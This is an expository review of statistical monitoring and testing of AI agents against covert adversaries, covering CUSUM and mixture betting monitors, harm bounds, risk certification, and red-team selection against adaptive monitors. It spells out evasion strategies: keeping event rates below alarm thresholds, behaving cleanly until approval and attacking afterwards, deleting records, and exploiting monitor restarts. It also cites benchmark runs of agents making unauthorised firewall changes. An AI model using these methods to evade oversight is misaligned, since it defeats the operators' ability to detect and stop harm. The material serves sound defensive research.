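The √γ in these results has a counterpart in covert communication, where a sender tries to hide from an observer that any message is being sent. In n uses of a noisy channel, the sender can transmit only on the order of √n bits without being noticed. Both limits have the same cause. Over n observations, a shift of μ adds nμ to the sum, while random fluctuations in the sum are of order √n. The shift therefore stays hidden as long as the total, nμ, is at most of order √n. Change detection replaces n with γ because a false alarm would end monitoring after about γ observations anyway.

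*On Covert Communication Against Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2021) studied a sender whose observer runs a change detector. Ramtin and colleagues note that the total power this sender can inject before detection is of order √γ, the same scaling as in their own result for a change in variance.

A square-root law also applies when the monitor has to hide. *Covert Bayesian Quickest Change Detection* (Lo and Bloch, 2026) considers a monitor that can learn about a change only by probing the system, while an adversary watches for probes. The monitor knows the probability of a change at each step, so without probing it can only wait until a change has almost certainly happened. Lo and Bloch prove that covert probing shortens the average delay by an amount of order √log(1/α), where α is the permitted probability of a false alarm, but leaves the leading term of the delay unchanged.

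### Where the scaling laws stop

The formulas for a covert adversary describe the best that any monitor can do, even one designed with exact knowledge of the attack distribution. A real monitor relies on a guess about that distribution and may take longer to detect the attack. An attacker who can vary the attack also has more options than one who must keep a single distribution until the alarm. The scaling laws therefore give only a lower bound on the harm a careful attacker can do.

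The proofs also concern the limit in which γ grows and the shift shrinks to zero. In discrete time, they require the amount by which the score overshoots its threshold to vanish, which Ramtin and colleagues verify for their Gaussian and exponential models. The approximation can be rough at finite γ. When the drift in the continuous-time model is γ^(−0.75), the delay should approach γ as γ grows, but γ exceeds the delay by 22% at γ = 100 and still by about 4% at γ = 100,000.

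In an earlier paper, *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of Covert Adversaries* (2024), Ramtin, Hare and colleagues analysed attacks on CUSUM that vary over time and do not require the adversary to know γ. They also introduced the idea of total damage before detection. The later papers obtain sharper formulas by assuming that the adversary knows γ and that the attack stays fixed. *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of Transient Adversarial Attacks* (2022) considers attackers who are present only temporarily. Its monitor uses the Shewhart rule, which tests each new observation separately instead of accumulating evidence.

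The running example shows how much an adaptive attacker can gain over a stationary one. Suppose the agent causes no events of its own, the attacker can cause one at will, and CUSUM has a threshold of 1,000. The attacker watches the score and causes an event only when the score is below 333, so the event, which triples the score, cannot trigger an alarm. About 4.4 clean tasks undo the rise from one event. The attacker can therefore cause events on about 18.6% of tasks indefinitely without triggering an alarm, well above the accepted 10%. The excess grows in proportion to the length of the run, without the √γ ceiling.

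This attack works because the monitor is tuned only to an event rate of 0.30. If a second CUSUM score were tuned to 0.15, its logarithm would rise by about 0.029 per task, so the score would reach 1,000 after roughly 240 tasks. An attacker who could see both scores would have to limit the event rate to about 0.124 to avoid an alarm.

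## Bounds on the harm done before the alarm

An attacker who watches the score can cause events indefinitely without triggering an alarm, but only up to a guaranteed maximum rate. The score is a fixed function of the recorded events, so a score below 20 limits how many events the record can contain.

Suppose K events have occurred in the first t tasks of the running example. The logarithm of the score is then K log 3 − (t − K) log(9/7). If the monitor has not yet raised an alarm, this is less than log 20, which rearranges to

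K < 2.2 + 0.186t.

After 1,000 tasks without an alarm, the record contains at most 188 events, 88 more than expected at the reference rate. The event that triggers the alarm can add one more, so the excess in a run of up to 1,000 tasks is at most about 89.

This bound is pathwise, meaning that it holds on every possible sequence of outcomes, and it involves no probability. It holds whether or not the attacker adapts, knows the monitor's code or chooses at random, and however small the attack's footprint is. An attacker who stays under the ceiling may never trigger an alarm, but the bound still limits how much harm that attacker can do.

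### Why a single alternative is not enough

Because the ceiling rises by 0.186 events per task instead of 0.10, the permitted excess reaches about 864 events in 10,000 tasks.

Even an attacker who never looks at the score can exploit this. A steady event rate of 0.18 produces 80 excess events per 1,000 tasks, yet the logarithm of the score falls by about 0.008 per task on average. Random fluctuations still raise the score to 20 in about 80% of runs, but in the rest the attack continues for as long as the agent runs. A steady rate of 0.15 produces 50 excess events per 1,000 tasks, and at most 33% of runs ever trigger an alarm.

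Singh proves that this happens with any fixed alternative. For every alternative, there is a range of event rates above the reference rate at which the log score drifts downwards. A steady attack in that range causes an expected excess of at least a constant times the number of tasks. At a rate of 0.15 in the running example, the constant is 0.05 × 0.67, so the expected excess is at least 33 events per 1,000 tasks.

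The reason is that the score compares only two rates. If p̂ is the share of tasks so far that produced an event, the log score equals

t × (relative entropy of p̂ from 0.10 − relative entropy of p̂ from 0.30).

A record with an event rate of 0.15 is closer in relative entropy to a rate of 0.10 than to one of 0.30, so it counts as evidence for normal behaviour, however long it gets.

An operator who knows how long the run will last can choose a better alternative. For 1,000 tasks, an alternative of 0.124 limits the excess to about 25 events. But a monitor this sensitive to small shifts reacts slowly to large ones. It halts an agent at the start of a run only after 14 events in a row, compared with three for the original score. Against a steady attack at 0.30, its average delay is 66 to 70 tasks instead of 20 to 27. If the run continues to 10,000 tasks, the permitted excess rises to about 129.

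### Bets that adjust to the record

The operator can let the bet depend on the results so far instead of choosing an alternative in advance. As in the monitor by Cao and colleagues, each task multiplies the score by 1 + λv, where λ is the size of the bet and v is now Y − 0.10. The running example keeps λ fixed at 20/9.

Shekhar and Ramdas (2021), in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*, use a rule that updates λ after every observation. They mainly test whether two streams of data come from the same distribution, but the rule works for any bounded quantity v. It starts with λ = 0 and moves λ in the direction that would have earned more on the latest observation. The steps get smaller as observations accumulate, and λ stays between −1/2 and 1/2.

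In the running example, the operator also has to keep λ from going below zero. A negative λ raises the score when events occur on fewer than 10% of tasks, so an unusually safe agent could push the score to 20. With this restriction, an event on the first task moves λ from 0 to its maximum of 1/2. The second task then multiplies the score by 1.45 if it has an event and by 0.95 if it doesn't.

Shekhar and Ramdas state a lower bound on this rule's score that holds for any sequence. They take it from a proof in Cutkosky and Orabona's *Black-Box Reductions for Parameter-free Online Learning in Banach Spaces* (2018). The paper is about online learning, which studies algorithms that make repeated decisions on data that an adversary may choose. Researchers in this field measure an algorithm by its regret, the difference between its total loss and the total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight.

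The proof treats betting as a problem of this kind:

1. Define the loss on each task as −log(1 + λv). The total loss is then minus the logarithm of the final score, so the log score equals the log score of the best fixed bet minus the regret.
2. Let S be the sum of all the v's, which is the number of excess events, and let Q be the sum of their squares. If S is positive, the fixed bet λ = S/(2Q + 2S) lies between 0 and 1/2. Since log(1 + x) is at least x − x² for x between −1/2 and 1/2, this bet earns a log score of at least S²/(4(Q + S)).
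3. The loss function curves enough that the updating rule has a regret of only about log Q. Subtracting the regret leaves a log score of at least S²/(4(Q + S)) − log Q.

No step assumes anything about how the data arose. A large enough excess therefore forces the score past 20 on every sequence.

For 150 events in 1,000 tasks, S is 50 and Q is 130. The fixed bet multiplies the score by at least about 32, but dividing by Q to account for the regret reduces this bound to about 0.25. The formula guarantees an alarm once the excess S reaches about 90.

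That figure is too optimistic, because Cutkosky and Orabona drop all constants at this step to keep the argument simple. Taken literally, the formula is false after one task, because the first bet is zero and the score is still exactly 1. A later theorem in their paper keeps the constants, with 1 + 4Q raised to the power 4.5 in place of Q. With that factor, the guaranteed limit in the running example is roughly 300 excess events in 1,000 tasks and 570 in 10,000.

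For 1,000 tasks, the limit is worse than the 89 from the original score. But it less than doubles when the run is ten times as long, while the original limit grows almost tenfold. The argument also covers graded outcomes, such as a severity between 0 and 1, because it only requires v to stay between −1 and 1.

### The mixture monitor

For yes-or-no events, Singh obtains a tighter limit by betting on many alternatives at once. The operator names the maximum number of tasks, H, and spreads H alternatives evenly between the reference rate and 1:

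r(j) = p0 + j(1 − p0)/(H + 1), for j = 1, 2, …, H.

For each alternative, the monitor keeps a score like the one in the running example, with r(j) in place of 0.30. It permanently halts the agent when the average of the H scores reaches 1/alpha. This is like splitting one unit of money equally among H gamblers, each betting on a different event rate. With p0 = 0.10 and H = 1,000, the rates r(j) run from 0.1009 to 0.9991.

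Singh proves three statements about this monitor and its rivals:

- If the event probability, given the history, never exceeds p0, the chance of an alarm within H tasks is at most alpha. Each score is a test supermartingale, so their average is too, and Ville's inequality applies.
- If H is at least 8, the number of excess events up to the alarm, or up to task H if there is no alarm, is at most √(½H(log(H/alpha) + ε)) + 1 on every sequence of outcomes, where ε = (1 − p0)/(4p0).
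- A monitor with one fixed alternative permits an expected excess that grows in proportion to H, as described above, whenever the attacker can hold the event rate in the range where its log score drifts downwards.

The proof of the second statement uses the relative-entropy formula for the log score. Suppose there has been no alarm by task t in the running example, with H = 1,000:

1. The average of the 1,000 scores is below 20. None of them is negative, so each one is below 20,000, and its logarithm is below 9.9.
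2. One of the alternatives lies very close to the observed event rate p̂. The relative entropy of p̂ from that alternative, multiplied by t, is less than ε, which is 2.25 here.
3. By the formula, t times the relative entropy of p̂ from 0.10 is therefore less than 9.9 + 2.25, or about 12.15.
4. Pinsker's inequality says that this relative entropy is at least 2(p̂ − 0.10)². The excess t(p̂ − 0.10) is therefore less than √(½ × 1,000 × 12.15), or about 78.
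5. The event that triggers the alarm adds at most one more.

Singh treats records separately when their event rate is very close to 0.10 or to 1, because step 2 does not work for them.

The bound is 79 excess events in 1,000 tasks and 270 in 10,000. Ignoring the logarithm, it grows like the square root of H. The monitor permits fewer excess events than the bound allows, partly because Pinsker's inequality is loose when the rates are near 0.10. The table compares the proved bound with the largest excess each monitor permits in the running example, counting the event that triggers the alarm.

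| Maximum tasks | Single alternative of 0.30 | Single alternative of 0.124 | Mixture | Proved bound for the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 14 | 11 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 89 | 25 | 37 | 79 |
| 10,000 | 864 | 129 | about 120 | 270 |

The mixture never does much worse than the better of the two single alternatives, and it doesn't require guessing the attack rate. It also reacts quickly to extreme attacks. With H = 1,000, one event on the first task raises its score to about 5.5, and a second event on the next task raises it to 37 and halts the agent.

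For any monitor with a 5% false-alarm bound, the harm an attacker can do before the alarm grows at least as fast as the square root of the run length. Raising the event rate steadily from 0.10 to 0.11 over 1,000 tasks would cause 10 excess events on average if nothing stopped the attack. The total relative entropy is about 0.54, so the total variation distance from normal behaviour is at most 0.52, and any such monitor misses the attack in at least 43% of runs. Over 10,000 tasks, an attacker who reduces the shift from 0.01 to about 0.003 has the same minimum chance of escaping detection and would cause about 32 excess events. The same square-root law limits covert attackers in change detection, with the average time to false alarm in place of the run length.

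### The best attack on each monitor

A pathwise bound covers every attack but may be far above what any attacker can achieve. Singh therefore used dynamic programming to calculate the best adaptive attack exactly for runs of 100 tasks. The method starts at the last task and works backwards. For every possible count of tasks and events so far, it finds the event probability that gives the attacker the largest expected excess.

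With a reference rate of 0.225 and alpha = 0.05, the best attack on the mixture monitor causes 13.73 excess events on average, below the proved bound of 21.57. The best attack on a monitor with a single alternative of 0.88 causes 35.22. At a reference rate of 0.45, the averages are 14.49 for the mixture and 24.40 for the same single alternative. When the maximum run doubles to 200 tasks at a reference rate of 0.225, the excess per task under the mixture falls from 0.137 to 0.099, which is consistent with the total excess growing roughly as the square root of the run length.

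The comparison overstates how well the mixture does, because 0.88 is a poor alternative for detecting moderate attacks. With a reference rate of 0.225, the score for that alternative drifts downwards at any steady event rate below 0.578. An alternative of 0.35 would limit the excess over 100 tasks to about 11.5 on every sequence, less than the 13.73 the mixture allows on average under the best attack. The mixture's advantage is that its excess grows slowly without the operator having to match the alternative to the length of the run.

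### The live trial

Singh's live runs used an agent with tools in a simulated bank from the AgentDojo benchmark. A second language model controlled the attack and was given the result of every earlier task, along with the monitor's rule and score. The reference rate and alpha were both 0.05. In each of 48 matched sets of runs, every monitor received the same 24 tasks. The event was a security violation, which occurred in about half of the tasks that the controller chose to attack.

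| Monitor | Runs halted | Average tasks executed | Average violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 48 | 24.00 | 12.00 |
| Single alternative of 0.50 | 38 of 48 | 16.69 | 4.71 |
| Mixture | 45 of 48 | 12.21 | 3.81 |

The mixture reduced violations by 68% compared with no monitor, and by 0.90 per run compared with the single alternative (95% interval 0.42 to 1.35).

Much of the reduction comes from ending runs early. The agent under the mixture monitor executed only about half of its tasks, and an operator loses the value of the rest. Early halting accounts for the whole difference between the two monitors. Violations occurred on 31% of executed tasks under the mixture and 28% under the single alternative, so the mixture did not make the controller more cautious.

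The controller was also a weaker attacker than the theory allows. If an attacked task produces a violation half the time and an untouched task never does, the best strategy causes an average of 5.62 violations against the mixture and 5.92 against the single alternative. The controller caused 3.81 and 4.71. A better attacker would do more harm under either monitor, and the gap between the two monitors could shrink from 0.90 violations to about 0.30.

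The trial also does not test the pathwise bound. For 24 tasks at a reference rate of 0.05, the bound permits about 12.4 excess events, but the runs without any monitor averaged only 10.8. A bound of this kind starts to restrict an attacker only in longer runs.

In still shorter runs, the choice of monitor matters little. Singh replayed recorded attacks of four tasks each, in which the agent had committed 2.00 violations on average, and either monitor would have reduced this to 1.56. In one set of eight-task recordings, the average would have fallen from 1.72 to 1.54 with the single alternative and to 1.58 with the mixture.

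Singh wrote this preprint alone and does not distribute the code or the task records, so readers cannot check the trial results against the data. They can still check the proof and recompute the best attacks from the published formulas.

### Harm that the bound leaves out

The bound counts only events above the reference rate, but a well-behaved agent's own rate may be far lower. Suppose the agent's rate is 0.05 and the reference rate is 0.10. An attacker can then add 50 events per 1,000 tasks without pushing the total rate above the reference. Singh adds this slack to the bound on expected harm as the term (p0 − true clean rate) × H. In the running example, the bound rises from 79 to 129 events for 1,000 tasks and from 270 to 770 for 10,000, where the slack accounts for most of the total.

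Slack is hard to avoid because the operator usually has to estimate the clean rate. After three events in 30 test tasks, the reference rate must be about 0.24 to be safe with 95% confidence, as calculated earlier. If the true clean rate is 0.10, this leaves room for an attacker to add 140 events per 1,000 tasks. A lower reference rate reduces the slack but makes false alarms more likely if the estimate is too low.

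The bound also doesn't protect against a single irreversible event. The monitor responds only after an outcome is recorded, and one event is rarely enough evidence. At a reference rate of 0.10, a fair bet can multiply the score by at most 10 after an event, so no event on the first task can raise it from 1 to 20. Even if one event could trigger the alarm, the money would already have left the account. To prevent the first such event, the operator has to block the action, for example by requiring approval for large transfers.

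The limit on the number of excess events also doesn't limit their severity. Thirty-seven excess events could be trivial policy violations or large thefts. The betting argument of Shekhar and Ramdas can account for each event's severity, but only on a scale with a fixed maximum. If that maximum is high enough for a catastrophe, every ordinary violation is a tiny fraction of it, so the monitor responds very slowly to ordinary violations.

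Harm that never enters the record doesn't affect the score. If an attacker can delete half of the events, the mixture monitor's limit of 137 recorded events in 1,000 tasks corresponds to 274 real ones. The true excess is then up to 174 instead of 37, and it again grows in proportion to the length of the run. Singh's bound assumes a trusted record for this reason.

It also assumes that an alarm ends the run for good. An operator who investigates, finds nothing and restarts the agent with a score of 1 gives the attacker a new allowance of excess events. Ten runs of up to 1,000 tasks permit about 370 excess events in total, compared with about 120 in a single run of 10,000.

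## Risk bounds from a finite test, and behaviour after the test ends

A monitor can limit harm only while it is running. Operators often rely on a test instead. They give the agent a set of trial tasks, count its errors, and approve it if there are few enough, expecting the same error rate in use.

Suppose the agent completes 300 independent trial tasks without an event. An agent with event rate p does this with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% at p = 0.0099 and lower at higher rates. The operator can therefore report an upper limit of about 1% on the event rate, with 95% confidence. One event in 300 tasks would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

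This is a PAC risk bound, short for "probably approximately correct". Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, write the general form as

P(R ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ,

where R is the true risk, meaning the average loss on a new task. With yes-or-no events, R is the event rate. The probability is over the random choice of test tasks. In the example δ is 0.05 and α is the limit that the operator calculates from the test.

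Only the sample is random in this statement. The event rate is fixed but unknown, and the bound does not give the probability that a particular approved agent is safe. Suppose a supplier delivers 10,000 agents that all have an event rate of 2%. About 23 of them will complete 300 tasks without an event, and the 1% limit will be wrong for all of them. The bound still holds, because it guarantees only that at most 5% of tests give a limit below the true rate.

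The tests must also be independent. If the 300 tests are 30 tasks run ten times each, and the agent does the same thing every time it repeats a task, the operator has only 30 independent results. The upper limit is then 9.5%.

### Choosing a setting with a risk bound

The operator often also wants to use the test to choose a setting. Suppose the agent gives each planned action a danger score and asks a person for approval when the score exceeds a cutoff. A lower cutoff prevents more events but interrupts people more often.

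Trying many cutoffs and keeping one that passes can invalidate the bound. If 20 cutoffs are all too risky, and each has a 5% chance of passing a test on its own fresh sample, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, avoid this problem when the risk changes in only one direction as the setting changes. Their main application is a model that returns a set of possible answers, such as the diagnoses that fit a brain scan. A larger set misses the true diagnosis less often. The method works the same way for the cutoff:

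1. For each cutoff, calculate an upper confidence limit on the risk from the test data.
2. Start with the most cautious cutoff and relax it for as long as the limit stays below α.
3. Use the last cutoff that passed.

The procedure needs no correction for the number of cutoffs. To end at a cutoff whose true risk exceeds α, it must first pass the cutoff where the true risk is exactly α, and it can do that only if the confidence limit there is below the true risk. This happens with probability at most δ.

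With 300 test tasks, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, a cutoff passes if it allows at most eight events. This limit comes from the exact binomial distribution, which Bates and colleagues recommend for yes-or-no losses. The simplest version of Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound for averages, would add 7.1 percentage points to the observed rate, so it could not certify a 5% bound even if the test had no events.

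Learn-then-Test drops the requirement that the risk change in one direction, so it can handle several settings at once. It treats "the risk of this setting exceeds α" as a null hypothesis and certifies the settings for which the data reject it. The method limits the probability of certifying even one bad setting to δ. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe several ways to do this, including:

- The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of settings. With 20 settings, each must pass at the 0.25% level, which allows at most five events in 300 tasks instead of eight.
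- Fixed sequence testing checks the settings in a set order, each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. It allows eight events per setting, but the operator must choose the order without looking at the test data.

The operator may then pick any certified setting, even using the same data, because the guarantee covers all certified settings at once. If no setting passes, the method certifies none.

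Both methods assume that the test tasks are independent draws from one distribution, and they use this assumption in two places. The first is in calculating how likely a bad setting is to produce a good result. Like the ordinary test that checks once, this calculation still works if the agent adapts. As long as the event probability never falls below 0.05, the chance of eight or fewer events in 300 tasks is at most 3.4%.

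The assumption also links the test to later use, because R is the risk on a new task from the same distribution. Bates and colleagues allow the model's training data to come from a different distribution, but the test tasks and later tasks must share one. Conformal thresholds rely on a similar link. Test results alone cannot establish this link, because they include no observations of later behaviour.

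### Approval followed by a change

An attacker who can influence the agent may wait until the operator has approved it before interfering. The agent then behaves exactly like a clean one during the test and has the same chance of approval. A 1% upper bound on its event rate can be correct for the test period even if the agent causes events on half of all later tasks, because the bound covers only the rate during the test.

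Car makers have exploited the same gap with defeat devices, which kept emissions low in official tests but not on the road. Singh cites this precedent and calculates how much harm such an attacker can do. The theorem requires four conditions:

- The attacker can see that the operator has approved the agent before the next task begins.
- The approval is permanent, and nobody inspects the later tasks.
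- While the attacker is inactive, everything the tester can observe has the same joint distribution as for a clean agent.
- The attacker keeps access after approval and can hold the event probability at v.

The third condition requires more than matching the average event rate, because a tester might notice an unusual order of events. An attacker who does nothing satisfies it without knowing how the test works or seeing its secret random choices.

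Let S₀ be the number of tasks after which the test approves a clean agent, and let n be the total number of tasks, including those after approval. Theorem 1 states that the attacker can cause an expected number of events after approval equal to

v × E[(n − S₀)₊],

where the plus sign means that a negative value counts as zero. To prove this, Singh compares a clean agent with an attacked one that produces the same observations before approval. The tester also makes the same random choices in both cases, so both agents win approval after the same task. Each remaining task then has an event probability of v.

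To illustrate this, suppose the operator reverses the running example's score to look for evidence of safety. A clean task now multiplies the score by 9/7, an event divides it by 3, and the operator approves the agent when the score reaches 20. An agent whose event probability is at least 0.30 on every test task has at most a 5% chance of approval, however it adapts. An agent that never causes events without an attacker is approved after 12 tasks. If an attacker then raises its event probability to 0.50, the remaining 88 tasks of a 100-task run will contain 44 events on average.

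For this type of rule, Singh also proves that the attacker's best strategy is to wait for approval and then attack at full strength. The proof assumes that attacks only raise the event probability, have no lasting effects on later tasks and carry no penalty for the attacker. The 5% guarantee still holds because it only limits approvals of agents with a high event rate during the test, and the attacked agent's rate was not high then.

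Over a fixed number of tasks, earlier approval gives an attacker more tasks in which to cause events. Suppose two tests each approve 95% of clean agents, one after 20 tasks and the other after 100. Over the first 100 tasks, an attacker with v = 0.50 can cause 38 events on average under the quick test and none under the slow one. But an operator who waits for the slow test usually plans to use the agent afterwards, when the attacker can still cause events.

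Corollary 1 covers that later use. Suppose approval allows H further tasks without inspection, and the test approves a clean agent with probability at least 1 − γ. The expected number of excess events, compared with leaving the agent clean, is then at least

H × (v − clean rate) × (1 − γ).

With 1,000 later tasks, an attack rate of 0.50, a clean rate of 0.01 and an approval probability of 0.95, this is 1,000 × (0.50 − 0.01) × 0.95, or about 466 excess events. The test affects the result only through its probability of approving a clean agent. A longer test, a better statistic or secret randomness does not change the result unless it changes that probability.

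A stricter test can reduce the expected excess by approving fewer agents. A test that allows no events in 300 tasks approves a clean agent with a 1% event rate only 4.9% of the time, so the expected excess falls to about 24. A test that allows six events approves 97% of such agents and still gives an upper limit of 3.9% on the event rate. Singh therefore compares tests only after fixing a minimum approval probability, since a test that approves no agents would otherwise rank best.

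More data can narrow the limit, but the test may need far more tasks. In one of Singh's examples, ruling out an event rate one percentage point above a reference rate of 0.45 takes about 22,942 test tasks on average, while the planned test had 40. An agent that passes the larger test could still change its behaviour afterwards.

The mathematics is simple, and Singh notes that earlier work had already established the qualitative possibility. The theorem shows that, under the four conditions, better testing alone cannot fully solve the problem. In Singh's experiments with simulated robots and tool-using agents, feasible attacks could also remain available after approval and cause additional violations. The theorem describes the worst case, however, and an operator whom nobody attacks suffers no excess.

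Changing one of the conditions can help. The operator can restrict access after approval, or keep monitoring and withdraw approval when evidence of trouble accumulates. The operator can also hide the end of the test from the opponent, but this supports a much narrower guarantee.

### Selection while an opponent adapts

In *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent*, Lyu and Xu (2026) study a player who practises a strategy against an opponent that learns. For example, a red team might look for attacks that get past a monitor whose operator fixes weaknesses as they appear. The player decides when to stop practising, then either recommends the strategy for one more game or abstains. A recommendation is correct if the strategy's chance of winning that game is at least a target q.

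Past wins alone, however many, cannot justify a recommendation. Suppose one opponent always leaves the strategy's chance of winning above the target, while another does so for n games and then lowers it. The first n games look the same against both, so a player who tends to stop and recommend the strategy right after game n will tend to do so against either opponent, and will be wrong against the second. To keep the probability of a wrong recommendation at or below ε, the player must stop and recommend at any given moment with probability at most ε.

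If the stopping time depends only on the visible results, the opponent can work out when the player will stop and repair the weakness then. Lyu and Xu prove that a valid rule of this kind recommends even a permanently good strategy with probability at most ε. The player has to keep the stopping time secret, because randomizing only the final decision still lets the opponent know when it will come.

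Their rule, called SPAR, spreads the decision over many games:

1. Draw a secret number between 0 and 1 before practice starts.
2. Keep a likelihood ratio that rises after a win and falls after a loss, but never let it exceed a small cap.
3. Whenever a win would push the ratio above the cap, move the surplus into a savings account.
4. Recommend the strategy when the savings reach the secret number.

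If the target is 0.60, ε = 0.05, and the ratio compares a winning chance of 0.65 with the target, a win multiplies the ratio by 13/12 and a loss multiplies it by 7/8. For a very long practice period, the cap and the starting value are both about 0.046. A first win adds 0.0038 to the savings. If a loss and two more wins follow, the savings rise to about 0.0051, so the probability that the rule has recommended the strategy by then is only 0.5%. Even an unbroken run of wins could take 260 games to produce a recommendation.

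Once the strategy falls below the target, the savings can grow by at most ε on average. This limits the probability of a wrong recommendation to ε, even if the opponent knows the rule and chooses the best time to repair the weakness.

This requires a long practice period. If the strategy starts at a margin Δ above the target, it needs on the order of q(1 − q)/(εΔ²) games, so reducing ε from 5% to 1% multiplies the number by five. If the winning chance could never change, the number would grow only with log(1/ε), and the same reduction would multiply it by about 1.5. The strategy's margin must also last for about as long as the practice period.

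### The replay results

Lyu and Xu tried a version that screens strategies before applying SPAR. They used 811 recorded runs from MonitoringBench, a benchmark for monitors of AI agents. In each run, a coding agent made an unauthorised change to a firewall. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 had scored how suspicious the agent's actions looked.

The researchers grouped the runs by how people or models had produced them and treated each group as one strategy. A replay drew runs at random from one group. At first, a run counted as a win if GPT-4.1 did not flag it. After GPT-5 had flagged runs of the same task twice, later runs of that task had to pass both monitors to count as wins. The strategy's chance of winning could therefore fall during practice but never recover. The selection methods received only the wins and losses.

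One group contained 58 runs that Claude Opus 4.6 had produced directly. Initially, 55 of them (95%) counted as wins. The target was 90%, so reclassifying three of those wins was enough to bring the strategy below it. Each method had at most 80 draws, and the researchers repeated the replay 100,000 times with ε = 0.05.

| Method | Recommendations that still met the target on the next play |
|---|---|
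| Screening followed by SPAR | 92.52% |
| Likelihood-ratio test | 45.17% |
| Binomial test | 17.09% |

The two ordinary tests would limit wrong recommendations to 5% if the strategy's chance of winning never changed. Here, early wins still counted as evidence after the monitor had improved. The likelihood-ratio test needed at least 56 further wins to reach its threshold, and the binomial test always used every remaining draw, so the monitor had plenty of time to change during either test.

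The 92.52% describes only the recommendations that the method made. It recommended correctly in 7.68% of replays and abstained in about 92%. Across all four groups and eleven targets, it made wrong recommendations in at most 3.67% of replays, within the 5% tolerance. The monitor in these replays followed a fixed updating rule and did not try to defeat the selection method, so the replays do not test the protection against a deliberate opponent, which rests on the proof.

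Simulations with a much larger budget produced more recommendations. In one, a strategy's chance of winning started at 80% and eventually fell to 59%, just below the target of 60%. In 94.5% of 20,000 runs, SPAR recommended the strategy while its chance of winning was still above the target. The binomial test used nearly the whole budget of 96,000 games, and in 94.6% of runs it recommended the strategy after its chance of winning had fallen below the target.

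More practice can make selection harder. In replays of rock-paper-scissors against a bot that learns its opponent's habits, with a target of 0.55, SPAR with screening made a correct recommendation in 8.81% of cases when 80 rounds were available and 1.55% when 200 were available. With 200 rounds, its first screen took 32 rounds instead of 2, which gave the bot more time to learn.

The guarantee also requires that a strategy that has fallen below the target not rise above it again while the player keeps using it. It covers only the next game and assumes the opponent isn't told that practice has ended. It therefore doesn't cover an attacker who sees the approval and has 1,000 tasks in which to exploit it.

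### Random samples of work in progress

An auditor can also keep sampling an agent's tasks while it is in use. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, ask whether such a sample stays representative when an adversary chooses each new record after seeing the current sample. The order of moves favours the auditor, because the adversary must submit each record before a random draw decides whether it enters the sample. If sampling stops at approval, an attacker can wait and act after the last draw.

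One standard method, reservoir sampling, keeps the first k records. Each later record, the i-th in the stream, enters with probability k/i and replaces a randomly chosen member of the sample. The auditor may want to estimate the share of records that contain a violation. For an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, Ben-Eliezer and Yogev prove that

k ≥ 2 ln(2/δ)/ε²

is enough against any adversary. With ε and δ both 0.05, the auditor needs 2,952 records, however long the stream is. For a stream that nobody adapts, Hoeffding's inequality gives 738, so the protection costs at most a constant factor.

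The usual proof fixes the number of violations in the stream and then treats the number in the sample as binomial. An adaptive adversary can make the number of violations depend on earlier draws, so the proof fails. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev instead track the difference between the sample's estimate and the true count, scaled to form a martingale.

The calculation is easiest when the auditor keeps each record independently with probability 0.10. In a stream of 1,000 records, a violation raises the difference by 0.009 if it enters the sample and lowers it by 0.001 if it doesn't. The expected change is 0.10 × 0.009 − 0.90 × 0.001 = 0, regardless of why the adversary submitted the violation, so a standard martingale inequality bounds the total error.

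An auditor often wants to answer many questions, say m, from one sample. The auditor can then divide δ by m, which replaces ln(2/δ) in the formula with ln m + ln(2/δ). The sample must then contain 6,081 records for 50 categories of violation and 14,004 for a million possible cutoffs on a payment amount.

The usual sample size for many questions can be too small against an adaptive adversary. For a stream fixed in advance, the required size depends on the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points from which the questions can pick out every subset. Questions of the form "is the amount at most b?" have a VC dimension of 1, because no cutoff can include the larger of two amounts without the smaller. The sample size needed for a fixed stream therefore does not depend on the number of cutoffs.

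An adaptive adversary can make such a sample unrepresentative. The adversary first submits 0.5. If the auditor keeps it, the next number is 0.75, and otherwise it is 0.25. The adversary continues to halve the remaining interval, moving up after a number enters the sample and down after one stays out. If the auditor never discards a sampled number, every number in the sample is smaller than every number outside it. When the auditor keeps a tenth of the stream, the sample is the smallest tenth, and its median is near the stream's 5th percentile.

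This attack needs extremely precise numbers, because halving an interval 1,000 times requires 1,000 binary digits. A field with a million possible values allows only about 20 halvings. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev refine the attack, but their proof needs about 10¹²⁴ possible values for a stream of 1,000 records. The logarithmic increase in sample size is therefore a practical defence for ordinary payment amounts.

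Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021) prove in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* that a finite sample can answer all the questions exactly when the questions are online learnable, meaning that their Littlestone dimension is finite. This dimension is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best learner when some question in the collection fits every answer. It is about 20 for cutoffs among a million values and infinite for cutoffs among all real numbers. *Robust Streaming, Sampling, and a Perspective on Online Learning* (2023) explains that the adaptive upper bound on sample size has the same form as the ordinary one, with the Littlestone dimension in place of the VC dimension.

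Reservoir sampling can also keep the sample representative throughout the stream, not only at the end. The required sample size then gains terms of order ln(1/ε) and ln ln n in the numerator, where n is the stream's length. For a million records, ln ln n is only 2.6. But the sample contains only records that already exist, so it cannot be used to predict an attack that has not begun.

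## Conformal coverage without exchangeability

Conformal prediction uses a sample of past cases to produce a set of possible answers for the next one. The set is designed to contain the true answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Coverage is the share of cases in which it does.

The coverage guarantee needs no assumption about the model, because a poor model produces larger sets. It does assume that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card changes the odds for the next.

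In split conformal prediction, the most common version, the operator keeps some labelled cases out of training and uses them for calibration. Suppose a language model answers multiple-choice questions and the operator has 99 calibration questions. Each possible answer gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigns to it, so answers that the model finds unlikely score high. The operator then takes three steps:

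1. Score the correct answer to each calibration question.
2. Sort the 99 scores and use the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new question, return every answer whose score is at most the threshold.

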